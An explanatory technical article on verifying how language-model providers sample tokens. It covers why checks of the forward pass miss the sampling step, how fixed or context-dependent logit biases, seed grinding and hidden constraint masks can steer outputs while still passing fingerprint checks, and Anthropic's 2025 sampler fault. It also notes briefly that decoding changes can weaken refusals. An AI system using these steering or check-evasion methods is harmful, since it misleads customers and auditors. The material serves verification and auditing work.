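# Verifying sampling parameters and randomness in language model outputs

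## How a token is chosen and why a proof of the forward pass does not cover it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in two steps. In the forward pass, the model uses its weights to compute logits from the text so far. Logits are raw scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. In the sampling step, a much smaller program adjusts those scores and picks a token. The new token is added to the text, and the two steps repeat.

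A company that runs a model for other people (the provider) controls both steps. Its customers receive only text, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, which presents a system for proving what a model computed. They cannot tell which model wrote the text, whether the provider rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised, or whether it sampled with the randomness it promised. Researchers have built many methods by which a verifier (a customer, an auditor, or an engineer at the provider) can check some of this. Most of them check the forward pass, where nearly all the computation happens and where a dishonest provider has the most to save. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking a provider's outputs, estimates that the sampling step typically takes a few dozen lines of code. This step takes almost no compute, but it determines which text comes out, and a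 check that ends at the logits does not constrain how the provider runs it.

### From logits to a token

A typical vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run. The forward pass therefore ends in a list of that many numbers, which can be negative and do not add up to a fixed total.

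Some adjustments change the logits directly. A logit bias adds a fixed number to one token's logit. Constrained decoding, which providers use to guarantee output in a format such as JSON, rules out every token that would break the format by setting its logit to minus infinity. Penalties lower the logits of tokens already in the text. Any of these can change which token has the highest logit, so they can affect the output even when the token is not chosen at random.

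Then comes the temperature, $T$, and with it the conversion of scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ after the adjustments so far, the softmax function gives that token the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature widens the gaps between logits and concentrates the probability on the top token, while a high one spreads it more evenly. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so engines switch to greedy decoding, which always takes the top token. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, does this for any temperature below 0.00001.

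Two filters usually follow. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps more tokens when the probability is spread more evenly. After either filter, the sampler rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

What remains is a random draw among the survivors, and there are two common ways to do it. In the inverse-CDF draw, the program lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, takes one random number $u$ from that interval, and returns the token in whose stretch $u$ falls:

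$$y = \min\{\, i : p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_i > u \,\}$$

In Gumbel-max sampling, every token gets a random number of its own, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$ with $u_i$ drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the program returns the token with the largest sum:

$$y = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

The second rule picks each token exactly as often as the first, without computing any probabilities. Dividing the sum by $T$ does not change the winner, so the winning token has the largest value of $z_i/T + g_i$, and therefore the smallest value of $(-\ln u_i)/e^{z_i/T}$. This quantity behaves like a random waiting time for an event that happens at rate $e^{z_i/T}$. Among several such events, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula. Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern engines, including vLLM, use Gumbel-max sampling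 because it runs faster on graphics processors, while Hugging Face's library uses the inverse-CDF draw.

A pseudorandom generator computes these numbers from a seed, so the same seed, after the same number of earlier draws, yields the same $u$ or $g_i$. If the logits and settings are also fixed, each method can select only one token. To use the seed, a verifier must also know which method the engine uses. Inverse-CDF sampling draws one number per step, while Gumbel-max sampling draws one for each token in the vocabulary, so the same seed will generally produce different texts under the two methods.

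### One forward pass, three distributions

In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the forward pass gives them the logits 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the token probabilities under three sampling settings, and the token that an inverse-CDF draw returns for two values of $u$.

| Setting | A | B | C | Token at u = 0.5 | Token at u = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | A | B |
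| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | A | A |
| Temperature 1, bias of +1.5 on B | 0.359 | 0.592 | 0.049 | B | B |

The forward pass is identical in all three rows. Halving the temperature makes C less than a fifth as likely. The bias raises B from a quarter of the probability to the most likely token, and under greedy decoding it would make B certain. These settings affect Gumbel-max sampling in the same way. If the seed yields the noise values −0.3, 1.1 and 0.4, the sums at temperature 1 are 1.7, 2.1 and 0.4, and the sampler picks B. At temperature 0.5 the same noise counts for half as much, so the sums are 1.85, 1.55 and 0.2, and the sampler picks A.

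The settings alone do not determine the distribution either, because engines apply them in different orders. According to its documentation, vLLM starts with the list of allowed tokens, excludes banned words, and then applies, in order, the logit bias, penalties, temperature, min-p (which drops tokens far less likely than the top one), top-k and top-p before drawing a token. By default, llama.cpp applies temperature after all the filters, according to the manual page for Debian's *llama-server*, and an operator can rearrange the whole sequence with one option.

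With the same three logits, a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, the order of the two steps determines whether C can ever appear. If temperature comes first, the probabilities flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. A and B together reach only 0.814, so top-p keeps C, which appears almost one time in five. If top-p comes first, A and B have their original probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245, which add up to 0.910, so top-p removes C. Two providers could therefore truthfully advertise "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" and serve different distributions. A customer who sets no parameters still gets defaults that someone else chose, such as the temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.95 and min-p of 0.05 listed in Debian's page.

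Some services return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text, and a customer might hope to read the settings off those. By default vLLM computes them from the logits as they stood before any bias, penalty or temperature. In the example it would return −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41 for all three rows of the table. (An earlier version of its sampler reported the values after the adjustments, so even the meaning of the number depends on the release.)

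### Why an honest rerun gives different text

Even an honest provider can return different answers when the same prompt is run again with the same settings, so comparing the two is not a reliable check. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines describes asking Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, so all the answers should have matched. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. At the 103rd, 992 runs went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

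The differences arise because computers store the model's numbers in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A forward pass contains an enormous number of such sums. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its low-level routines choose the order of addition partly by the size of the batch. A customer's logits therefore shift slightly with the number of other people using the service. Many engineers blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines reject that explanation for the forward pass because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave identical bits each time.

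A slight shift usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but occasionally it does, when the draw falls very close to a boundary. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the boundary between A and B lies at 0.6652. If rounding lowers A's logit by 0.002, the boundary moves to 0.6648, and a draw of $u$ = 0.6650 returns B instead of A. Every later token is then conditioned on a different text. A shared seed does not prevent this, because it fixes $u$ but not the boundary.

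One remedy is to rewrite the routines so that the order of addition does not depend on the batch. All 1,000 of the Feynman answers were then identical, but the new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job that took vLLM 26 seconds by default took 55 seconds with a first version of the routines and 42 with an improved one. Karvonen and colleagues agree that this makes checking simple when provider and verifier use the same hardware and software. They doubt that it will cover real deployments, which mix several types of processor and custom code.

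Solberg goes further and drops floating point altogether. A cryptographic proof concerns exact relations between whole numbers, so Sable replaces the model with an integer version with fixed rounding rules. Reruns then agree to the last bit. But the integer version is a slightly different model. For Qwen2.5-32B, it makes the same greedy choice as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions on a standard test text. The loss on benchmarks looks much smaller. Two Qwen3 models lose at most 1.6 points on the MMLU knowledge test and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Many of the mismatches are therefore probably between continuations that are about equally good.

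The third option is to accept small differences. The verifier feeds the provider's finished text through the model in a single pass and checks that the numbers at each position match within some tolerance. Because the verifier reads the provider's own tokens as context, an early difference does not spread to later positions. A single pass is also faster than generating token by token, since the computer can process all the positions in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to five times. Most practical checks of the forward pass work this way, but they take the provider's tokens as given and so do not check how the provider chose them.

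### What a check of the forward pass leaves open

Several of these checks use a fingerprint, which is a compressed record of the model's activations (the intermediate numbers of the forward pass). The provider sends it with the text. TOPLOC, for example, records the largest values in the model's final hidden layer. The verifier needs the model's weights to recompute these values, so customers of closed models cannot run the check.

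Cryptographic proofs remove that need with two tools. A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data, here the weights, so the provider cannot later change them unnoticed. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about the hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for using both tools with language models. A provider may quietly serve a smaller model to cut costs, and such a proof lets a provider show that it ran the right model without disclosing the model's parameters.

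Either kind of check can be sound and still miss the sampling step. Write $W$ for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the response and $F$ for the forward pass. A fingerprint or a proof of the forward pass supports the claim that at every position $t$ the logits were

$$z_t = F(W, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

up to rounding in the case of a fingerprint. The customer would also like to know that

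$$y_t = S(z_t, \theta, r_t)$$

where $S$ is the promised sampling step, $\theta$ the promised decoding settings and $r_t$ the random numbers. The first claim does not imply the second. It hardly constrains the response at all, because $F$ accepts any text as input.

The logits at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so one pass over a finished text gives the same logits that step-by-step generation would have given had it produced that text. (In Solberg's integer model they are exactly the same, and the prover relies on this to handle a whole response in one pass.) A provider can therefore write whatever it wants, by hand or with another model, run the right model over the result, record the activations and pass the check. In the three-token example, a provider could return C every time, although honest sampling at temperature 1 would return it 9% of the time, and the logits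 would still be 2, 1 and 0. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a fingerprint proves "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity", because it shows that some forward pass produces these activations from this text but not where the text came from.

How much this matters depends on the provider's motive. Karvonen and colleagues partly defend fingerprints on economic grounds, arguing that a provider saves nothing by generating text with a degraded model because it must still run the correct model's expensive forward pass to obtain valid activations. That seems too strong given their own figure for the speed of a single pass. A provider could draft the response with a much cheaper model, then run the advertised model over the draft at a third to a fifth of the usual cost, and might well save money overall. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proofs that include sampling,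 calls this trick "laundering". Song adds that the provider has done nothing wrong if every token of the final text obeys the sampling rule, since drafting with a small model and checking with a large one is speculative decoding, an accepted way to save time. Only the tokens that break the rule are a violation, and finding them requires checking the sampling step. The economic defence also doesn't apply to a provider who is willing to pay for the full computation and wants to change the content of the text.

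This matters for safety audits because test results describe a model under particular decoding settings, and the same weights can behave differently with a different temperature, bias or mask. FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* raises the question of how verifiable inference could ensure that deployed systems correspond to the evaluated ones. A check that stops at the logits can establish this correspondence only for the weights.

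FlashProve, Anthropic's 2026 system of zero-knowledge proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, does not check sampling, according to Solberg's comparison. By default, each proof covers one token, the greedy continuation of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. This mode also accepts a reply that the provider has cut short, because the beginning of a valid reply passes the same check.

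Sable's statement is wider. It includes the committed weights, the prompt, the response, the temperature, the maximum length, the tokens that may end the response, and a value from the client that goes into the seed. The proof covers the stopping rule and, at every generated position, an inverse-CDF draw in integer arithmetic. Rounding in this sampler makes it impossible to draw any token less than about one eight-thousandth as likely as the top one, which a customer would need to know. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer model in Sable's serving engine, and it costs about 6 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one exposes a few values derived from the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the model, so the system currently suits only models whose weights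 are already public.

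## How far a provider can steer outputs through decoding alone

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to recommend running shoes, and the model is about to name one of two brands, each a single token with probability 0.5. The provider adds 2 to the logit of the first brand. At temperature 1, that brand's probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+1} \approx 0.88$$

A logit bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by $e^{b}$, which is about 7.4 here. vLLM applies the bias before the temperature, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the effective bias and the brand appears 98% of the time. Under greedy decoding, even a bias of 0.01 would make the brand certain to appear.

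A fixed bias acts at every position, including those where a shoe brand makes no sense. If the brand has a probability of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 unrelated positions, it appears by accident in about one in ten responses without the bias and in more than seven in ten with it. A careful provider would apply the bias only where the model is choosing a brand, so the bias would have to depend on the preceding text.

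In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) derived the best correction that depends on the text so far, then measured how much of its benefit remains when the sampler must add the same vector of biases at every step.

### The correction that imitates retraining

Developers often adjust a finished model by reinforcement learning, which makes responses with a high reward more likely. They usually add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far a distribution $q$ lies from another distribution $p$:

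$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes the complete response $y$ to some prompt, $R(y)$ the reward for that response, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution $q$ that maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

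The solution takes two steps. First define a reweighted version of the original model,

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Then solve this definition for $R(y)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is largest when $q$ equals $q^*$. Ideal training therefore produces the original model with each response's probability reweighted by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$.

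A sampler works one token at a time, so it needs the same result for single tokens. Write $h$ for the text so far, including the prompt, and $v$ for a candidate next token. Let $Z(h,v)$ be the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over all the ways in which the original model might finish the response after writing $v$. The responses that begin with $h$ and $v$ then carry a total weight proportional to $p(v \mid h)\,Z(h,v)$. At temperature 1, $p(v \mid h)$ is proportional to $e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is the token's logit, so

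$$q^*(v \mid h) = \frac{e^{z_v + \log Z(h,v)}}{\sum_w e^{z_w + \log Z(h,w)}}$$

This is ordinary softmax sampling from the original logits plus a correction, $\log Z(h,v)$. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) had already reached the optimum of a similar objective by combining a frozen model's logits with those of a function that predicts future reward.

The correction is easiest to understand when the reward is 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. Then $Z(h,v)$ is the chance that the original model will reach the correct answer if it writes $v$ next. If a token halves this chance, the correction lowers its logit by 0.69 relative to a token that leaves the chance unchanged.

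A sampler that can apply a different correction at each position can therefore imitate a retrained model without changing the weights. This works for any model $q$ with the same vocabulary, not only one trained with reinforcement learning, because adding $\log q(v \mid h) - \log p(v \mid h)$ to the logits turns the original model's distribution into that of $q$. A fingerprint would confirm that the provider ran the advertised model, even though the customer would receive text drawn from $q$'s distribution.

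The main obstacle is computing the correction, because $Z(h,v)$ averages over every possible continuation, and there are far too many to list. A provider could estimate it by sampling, but 50 trial continuations for each of 20 candidate tokens would mean generating 1,000 continuations for every token in the final text. Practical methods use approximations. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), for example, scores only the top few candidates that the base model proposes, because scoring the full vocabulary would take too much computation. Seed grinding (trying many seeds in private and using one that gives a preferred output) can steer outputs with less computation, and it doesn't change any declared setting.

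Top-k and top-p filters are another limit. The derivation assumes that every token keeps some probability, but these filters set most probabilities to zero, and no finite correction applied afterwards can bring a token back. vLLM applies the logit bias before the filters, so a large enough bias can lift a token into the surviving set and may push another one out. The necessary bias can be large. For example, raising a token's probability from one in a million to one half takes a bias of 13.8.

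### Learning one vector for every position

Cohen and colleagues designed their method for organisations that can use a model only through an API. Many such services accept logit biases from customers, so an organisation can adapt the model without seeing its weights. The method also needs the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* that customers could steer closed models effectively with access to logits and a little task data. Many commercial services withhold the logits from customers, as they note, but a provider always has them.

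The estimate starts with rollouts, which are complete responses that the unmodified model writes to a set of training problems. A program grades each response and picks positions in it at random. For the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the researchers drew 64 rollouts per problem and 128 positions from each. If the sampled positions are numbered from 1 to $N$, with $v_i$ the token at position $i$, $h_i$ the text before it and $R_i$ the reward of the whole response, the estimate for token $v$ is

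$$\hat{Z}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,v_i = v}\frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{p(v \mid h_i)}$$

Dividing by $p(v \mid h_i)$ makes $\hat{Z}(v)$ an unbiased estimate of the average $e^{R/\beta}$ that would result from inserting $v$ at a random position and letting the model continue. Without the division, common tokens would score highly just for being common, and each token's score would mainly reflect the contexts in which the model is already likely to produce it.

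Suppose we sample 1,000 positions and count only correct responses. One token has a probability of 10% at every position and appears 100 times, 60 of them in correct responses. Each of those 60 is weighted by the inverse of the token's probability, 10, so the token's estimate is 600/1,000 = 0.6. Another token has a probability of 1% at every position and appears 10 times, 3 of them in correct responses. Each of those 3 has a weight of 100, so the estimate is 0.3. The first token should get a logit 0.69 higher than the second, but the second estimate rests on only three responses. The method is generally weak on rare tokens for this reason.

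The last step sets the bias for each token to $\log(\alpha + \hat{Z}(v))$ minus the average of that quantity over the vocabulary. The small constant $\alpha$ prevents a bias of minus infinity for tokens that never appeared in a successful rollout, and it pulls weakly supported estimates towards a common value. The procedure requires neither gradients nor access to the weights.

### What the learned vector achieved

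The accuracy tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with greedy decoding. On the 5,000 MATH test problems, the vector raised the score from 30.30% to 33.14%, or 142 more correct answers. The 95% confidence intervals, about 1.3 points either way, do not overlap. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test set had only 45 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers, with an uncertainty of about 13 points on each score. On GSM8K, the vector only slightly improved the base score of 33.89%, which has an uncertainty of 2.5 points. Only the MATH result is solid evidence of an effect.

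The bias vector has about 128,000 entries, one for each token in the vocabulary. Conventional reinforcement learning, which trained about ten million added parameters, did better. A cruder version of the bias, with one shared value for each of 32 groups of similar words, stayed close to the base model, which suggests the useful signal is in individual tokens.

Of the 5,739 different tokens in the biased model's responses, the vector made 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely. The largest boosts went to tokens that end the response. The most suppressed tokens included "Question", "Examples", "Explanation" and "Lesson", which often mark the point where the model stops solving the problem and starts writing text that resembles a worksheet or web page. The grader counts an answer it cannot extract as wrong, so part of the gain may come from cleaner endings and formatting. Cohen and colleagues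 write that the vector cannot supply correct reasoning.

They learned additional vectors with a reward for short answers and chose settings that preserved accuracy on validation problems. The table gives the mean answer length on MATH problems, in tokens.

| Model | Original | Fixed logit bias | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 316 | 299 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 941 | 864 | 466 |
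| Qwen3-4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The bias shortened Gemma's answers by 5% and Llama's by 8%. It had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, probably because most of that model's answers reached the experiment's 1,024-token cap with or without the bias. In Llama, the vector suppressed tokens including "Explanation" and "Check", so a provider that used such a vector to save computing costs could also remove some of the model's own checking. A provider that bills by the token would have the opposite incentive and could learn a vector that makes answers longer.

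Mathematics is probably a hard test for this kind of steering, because the right next step changes from problem to problem. A brand preference, a tone or a habit of leaving out caveats depends much more on particular words, which a fixed vector can directly make more or less likely. Researchers have also found that changes to decoding can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### How far a fixed vector can be trusted to work

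A fixed vector $\delta$ reproduces the ideal correction exactly if

$$\log Z(h,v) = \delta(v) + c(h)$$

for every text $h$ and token $v$. The term $c(h)$ may vary with the text because adding the same number to all logits does not change the probabilities. In words, the correction must favour and disfavour the same tokens by the same amounts everywhere. Real text rarely behaves like that, since the word "not" may lead to the right answer in one sentence and to a wrong one in the next.

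For the inexact case, Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement. Let $J$ be the expected reward, with possible rewards from 0 to $M$. Let $V$ be the variance of the reward among the original model's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and $n$ the length of the response. Finally, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error at any position, measured as the Euclidean distance over the whole vocabulary between $\log Z$ and the vector, after the best choice of $c(h)$. Then

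$$J(\delta) - J(0) \;\ge\; \frac{V}{M}\left(1 - e^{-M/\beta}\right) - M\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{8}}$$

The first term is a guaranteed gain for the ideal correction. It depends on variance because reweighting can only help where the original model sometimes does well and sometimes badly. The second term is the loss from using the same vector everywhere, and it grows with the length of the response.

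The bound is very weak for realistic numbers. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0, and the model solves every problem 30% of the time, then $V$ is 0.21 and the first term is at most $V$. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the second term is 11.2 times $\varepsilon$. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$, which is summed over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, is below 0.019. It also doesn't cover the accuracy experiments, which gave wrong answers a reward of minus infinity. The gain on MATH is an empirical result, and the theory mainly explains why it should be modest.

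A constant vector is much more powerful when it is added inside the network. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer for four base models and left the original weights unchanged. On GSM8K and MATH, these vectors matched the accuracy of fully tuned models and in several cases exceeded it. Later layers can presumably turn the same shift into different effects in different contexts. Unlike a bias in the sampler, these vectors change the activations, so a fingerprint of the forward pass might detect them.

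### Corrections from a second model

A provider that wants corrections suited to the context can take them from a smaller model. It needs two copies, one tuned for the desired behaviour and one untuned. If tuning reached its optimum, the formula for $q^*$ implies that the log-probabilities of the two copies differ by the small model's own $\log Z(h,v)$, up to a constant at each position. The sampler adds this difference to the large model's logits:

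$$z_v^{\text{large}} + \lambda\left(z_v^{\text{tuned}} - z_v^{\text{untuned}}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. *Drift* (2025), a method for adapting responses to a user's preferences, gives this form and notes that it avoids computing the intractable $Z$. The result can be no better than the small model's prediction of where a response is heading, and the provider has to run both copies alongside the large model.

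*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) applied the same arithmetic to one model before and after alignment training, so that developers could compare different strengths of that training without repeating it. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) extended the approach to long chains of reasoning. It also discusses a privacy arrangement in which a guiding model on the user's device steers a central one. Either the user or the provider can therefore steer the output, depending on who chooses the guiding model.

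### How output constraints shift probabilities

Constrained decoding changes the distribution even when the provider only wants valid output. Suppose a form accepts two answers, "Yes" and "Not sure". Without constraints, the model begins with "Yes" 40% of the time and "Not" 60% of the time. After "Not", it usually continues with "yet" and writes "sure" only 5% of the time. "Not sure" therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%.

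The sampler masks every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer. At the first step, it permits both "Yes" and "Not". After "Not", it permits only "sure", so the probability of "sure" rises from 5% to 100%.

| Method | "Yes" | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 40% | 3% |
| Generate freely, discard invalid answers | 93% | 7% |
| Mask at each step | 40% | 60% |

The unconstrained model is 13 times as likely to answer "Yes" as "Not sure", but the mask makes "Not sure" the more common answer. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated this distortion and set two requirements for avoiding it. Every output should obey the grammar (the formal rules for permitted text), and the permitted outputs should keep their relative probabilities. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the second requirement as an equation, in which the ratio between the probabilities of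 any two valid outputs is the same with and without the constraint. The method in the second row of the table, discarding invalid answers, meets this requirement but takes a great deal of computation when the model seldom writes a valid one.

The ideal solution has the same form as the correction for a reward. If valid outputs have a reward of 0 and invalid ones have a reward of minus infinity, $Z(h,v)$ is the chance that the unconstrained model finishes with a valid output after writing $v$. In the example, this is 1 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Not". Adding $\log 0.05$, about −3.0, to the logit of "Not" restores the 93% to 7% split.

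Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call this chance future validity and prove that masking is exact only when future validity is the same for all permitted tokens. A model that almost always writes valid output without masking comes close to this condition, so masking distorts its outputs little. Otherwise the distortion can be large. Nie and colleagues measured it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outputs. This distance is 0.53 in the example above. For Qwen3-8B and small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. On strings of nested brackets it reached 0.996, though the unconstrained model wrote valid strings there only about once in ten million attempts. Speculative decoding does not remove the distortion, because it reproduces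 whatever distribution the provider supplies, and the usual software supplies the masked one.

Nie and colleagues also prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. If the set of permitted outputs is small, a program can remove the error completely by listing them all. Park and colleagues' method for larger grammars learns from the dead ends in earlier samples, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), it can take thousands of samples to start converging.

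*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster approximation. Masking software already tracks the output's position in the grammar. The paper uses that information, along with 1,000 unconstrained completions per grammar, to train a small predictor of whether the output will end up valid. The sampler adds the logarithm of the prediction to each permitted token's logit. On 14 grammars for expressions about binary numbers, with Mistral-7B as the model, this method cut the average KL divergence from the ideal distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under plain masking. The faster of its two full versions took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking and 16.6 for Park and colleagues' method. Results on database queries were more mixed, and plain masking was still the most accurate on one of the four tasks. *GrammarRL* (2026)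 instead trains the model with the mask in place, which changes the weights, so it goes beyond decoding alone.

Constraints can still be useful. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that they help when they match the programming language that the task requires, and that the small Gemma-2-2B benefits more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B. But requiring valid JSON does not determine how likely each valid output should be, so two honest providers with identical weights can give the same permitted answers in very different proportions if one uses a plain mask and the other a correction. A provider can also steer outputs by choosing which ones to permit. The form in the example did not allow "Not yet", the model's most likely answer, and a hidden mask could remove a competitor's name in the same way. A verifier therefore needs to know both the constraint and how the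 sampler applied it. Song's design for FlashProve-Next includes proofs of constraint masks.

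## Two changes to the sampler in live services: Anthropic's 2025 fault and Google's watermark

In August 2025, a bug made the sampler behind some of Anthropic's Claude models drop the most likely token. In 2024, Google began replacing the ordinary random draw in its Gemini chatbot with one steered by a secret key, so that it could later recognise Gemini's text. Neither change altered the model's weights, and users would have had little chance of noticing either from the answers.

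### The operation that lost the likeliest token

Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Three separate faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025, and Anthropic explained them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Effect | Models | Period in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Worse answers, for up to 16% of requests at the peak | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
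| Misconfigured TPU servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 28 August (Sonnet 4: 2 September) |
| Approximate top-k on TPUs | Likeliest token sometimes missing | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Opus 3: 12 September) |

Only the top-k fault clearly occurred in the sampling step. The misconfigured servers also caused errors during token generation. In its postmortem, Anthropic attributes these to a performance optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, but does not say where in the computation this happened.

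Karvonen and colleagues' introduction describes these two faults as a single bug that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and so produced the Thai and Chinese characters. The postmortem attributes the characters to the misconfigured servers. The distinction matters when trying to spot such a fault by reading the text, because a sampler that only loses its top token picks from the next candidates, which are often sensible words. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, losing A at temperature 1 leaves B with 73% and C with 27%, while greedy decoding would return B every time.

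The fault arose from a mismatch of number formats. Claude's sampler uses top-p, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, so it must rank the tokens by probability. The models compute these probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, while the TPU's vector processor works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format. By default, XLA, the compiler that translates the model's code into TPU instructions, converts some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations that should identify the same token as most likely may then use different numbers.

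A simplified case (not Anthropic's actual code) shows how a token can vanish this way. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4017. Near 0.4, bf16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so the probability is rounded to 0.4023. One operation finds the maximum in bf16 and gets 0.4023. Another then keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least that maximum. The top token's 32-bit probability is still 0.4017, so it is dropped.

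Anthropic's engineers had found in December 2024 that the sampler occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and they had added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code and removed the workaround, because they believed the rewrite fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate top-k operation, which the servers used to find the most likely tokens quickly, although it could make mistakes among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results.

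The fault also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic says in its postmortem that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But batch size changes with load, so this fault may have varied with load anyway, and a customer could not have told from outside whether it was an accident or a policy.

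### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed it

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics ran throughout but did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token in the middle of a long answer may not lower the score on a benchmark that grades only the final result. The evaluations were also too noisy to pick up small changes. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it hard to find examples to study.

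The three faults were harder to diagnose because they overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change made that day, which had increased the number of misrouted requests.

Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the top-k fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too, as a precaution. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Sonnet 4 among the affected models and dates the end of the problem to 5 September, so the extent of the fault on that model remains unclear.

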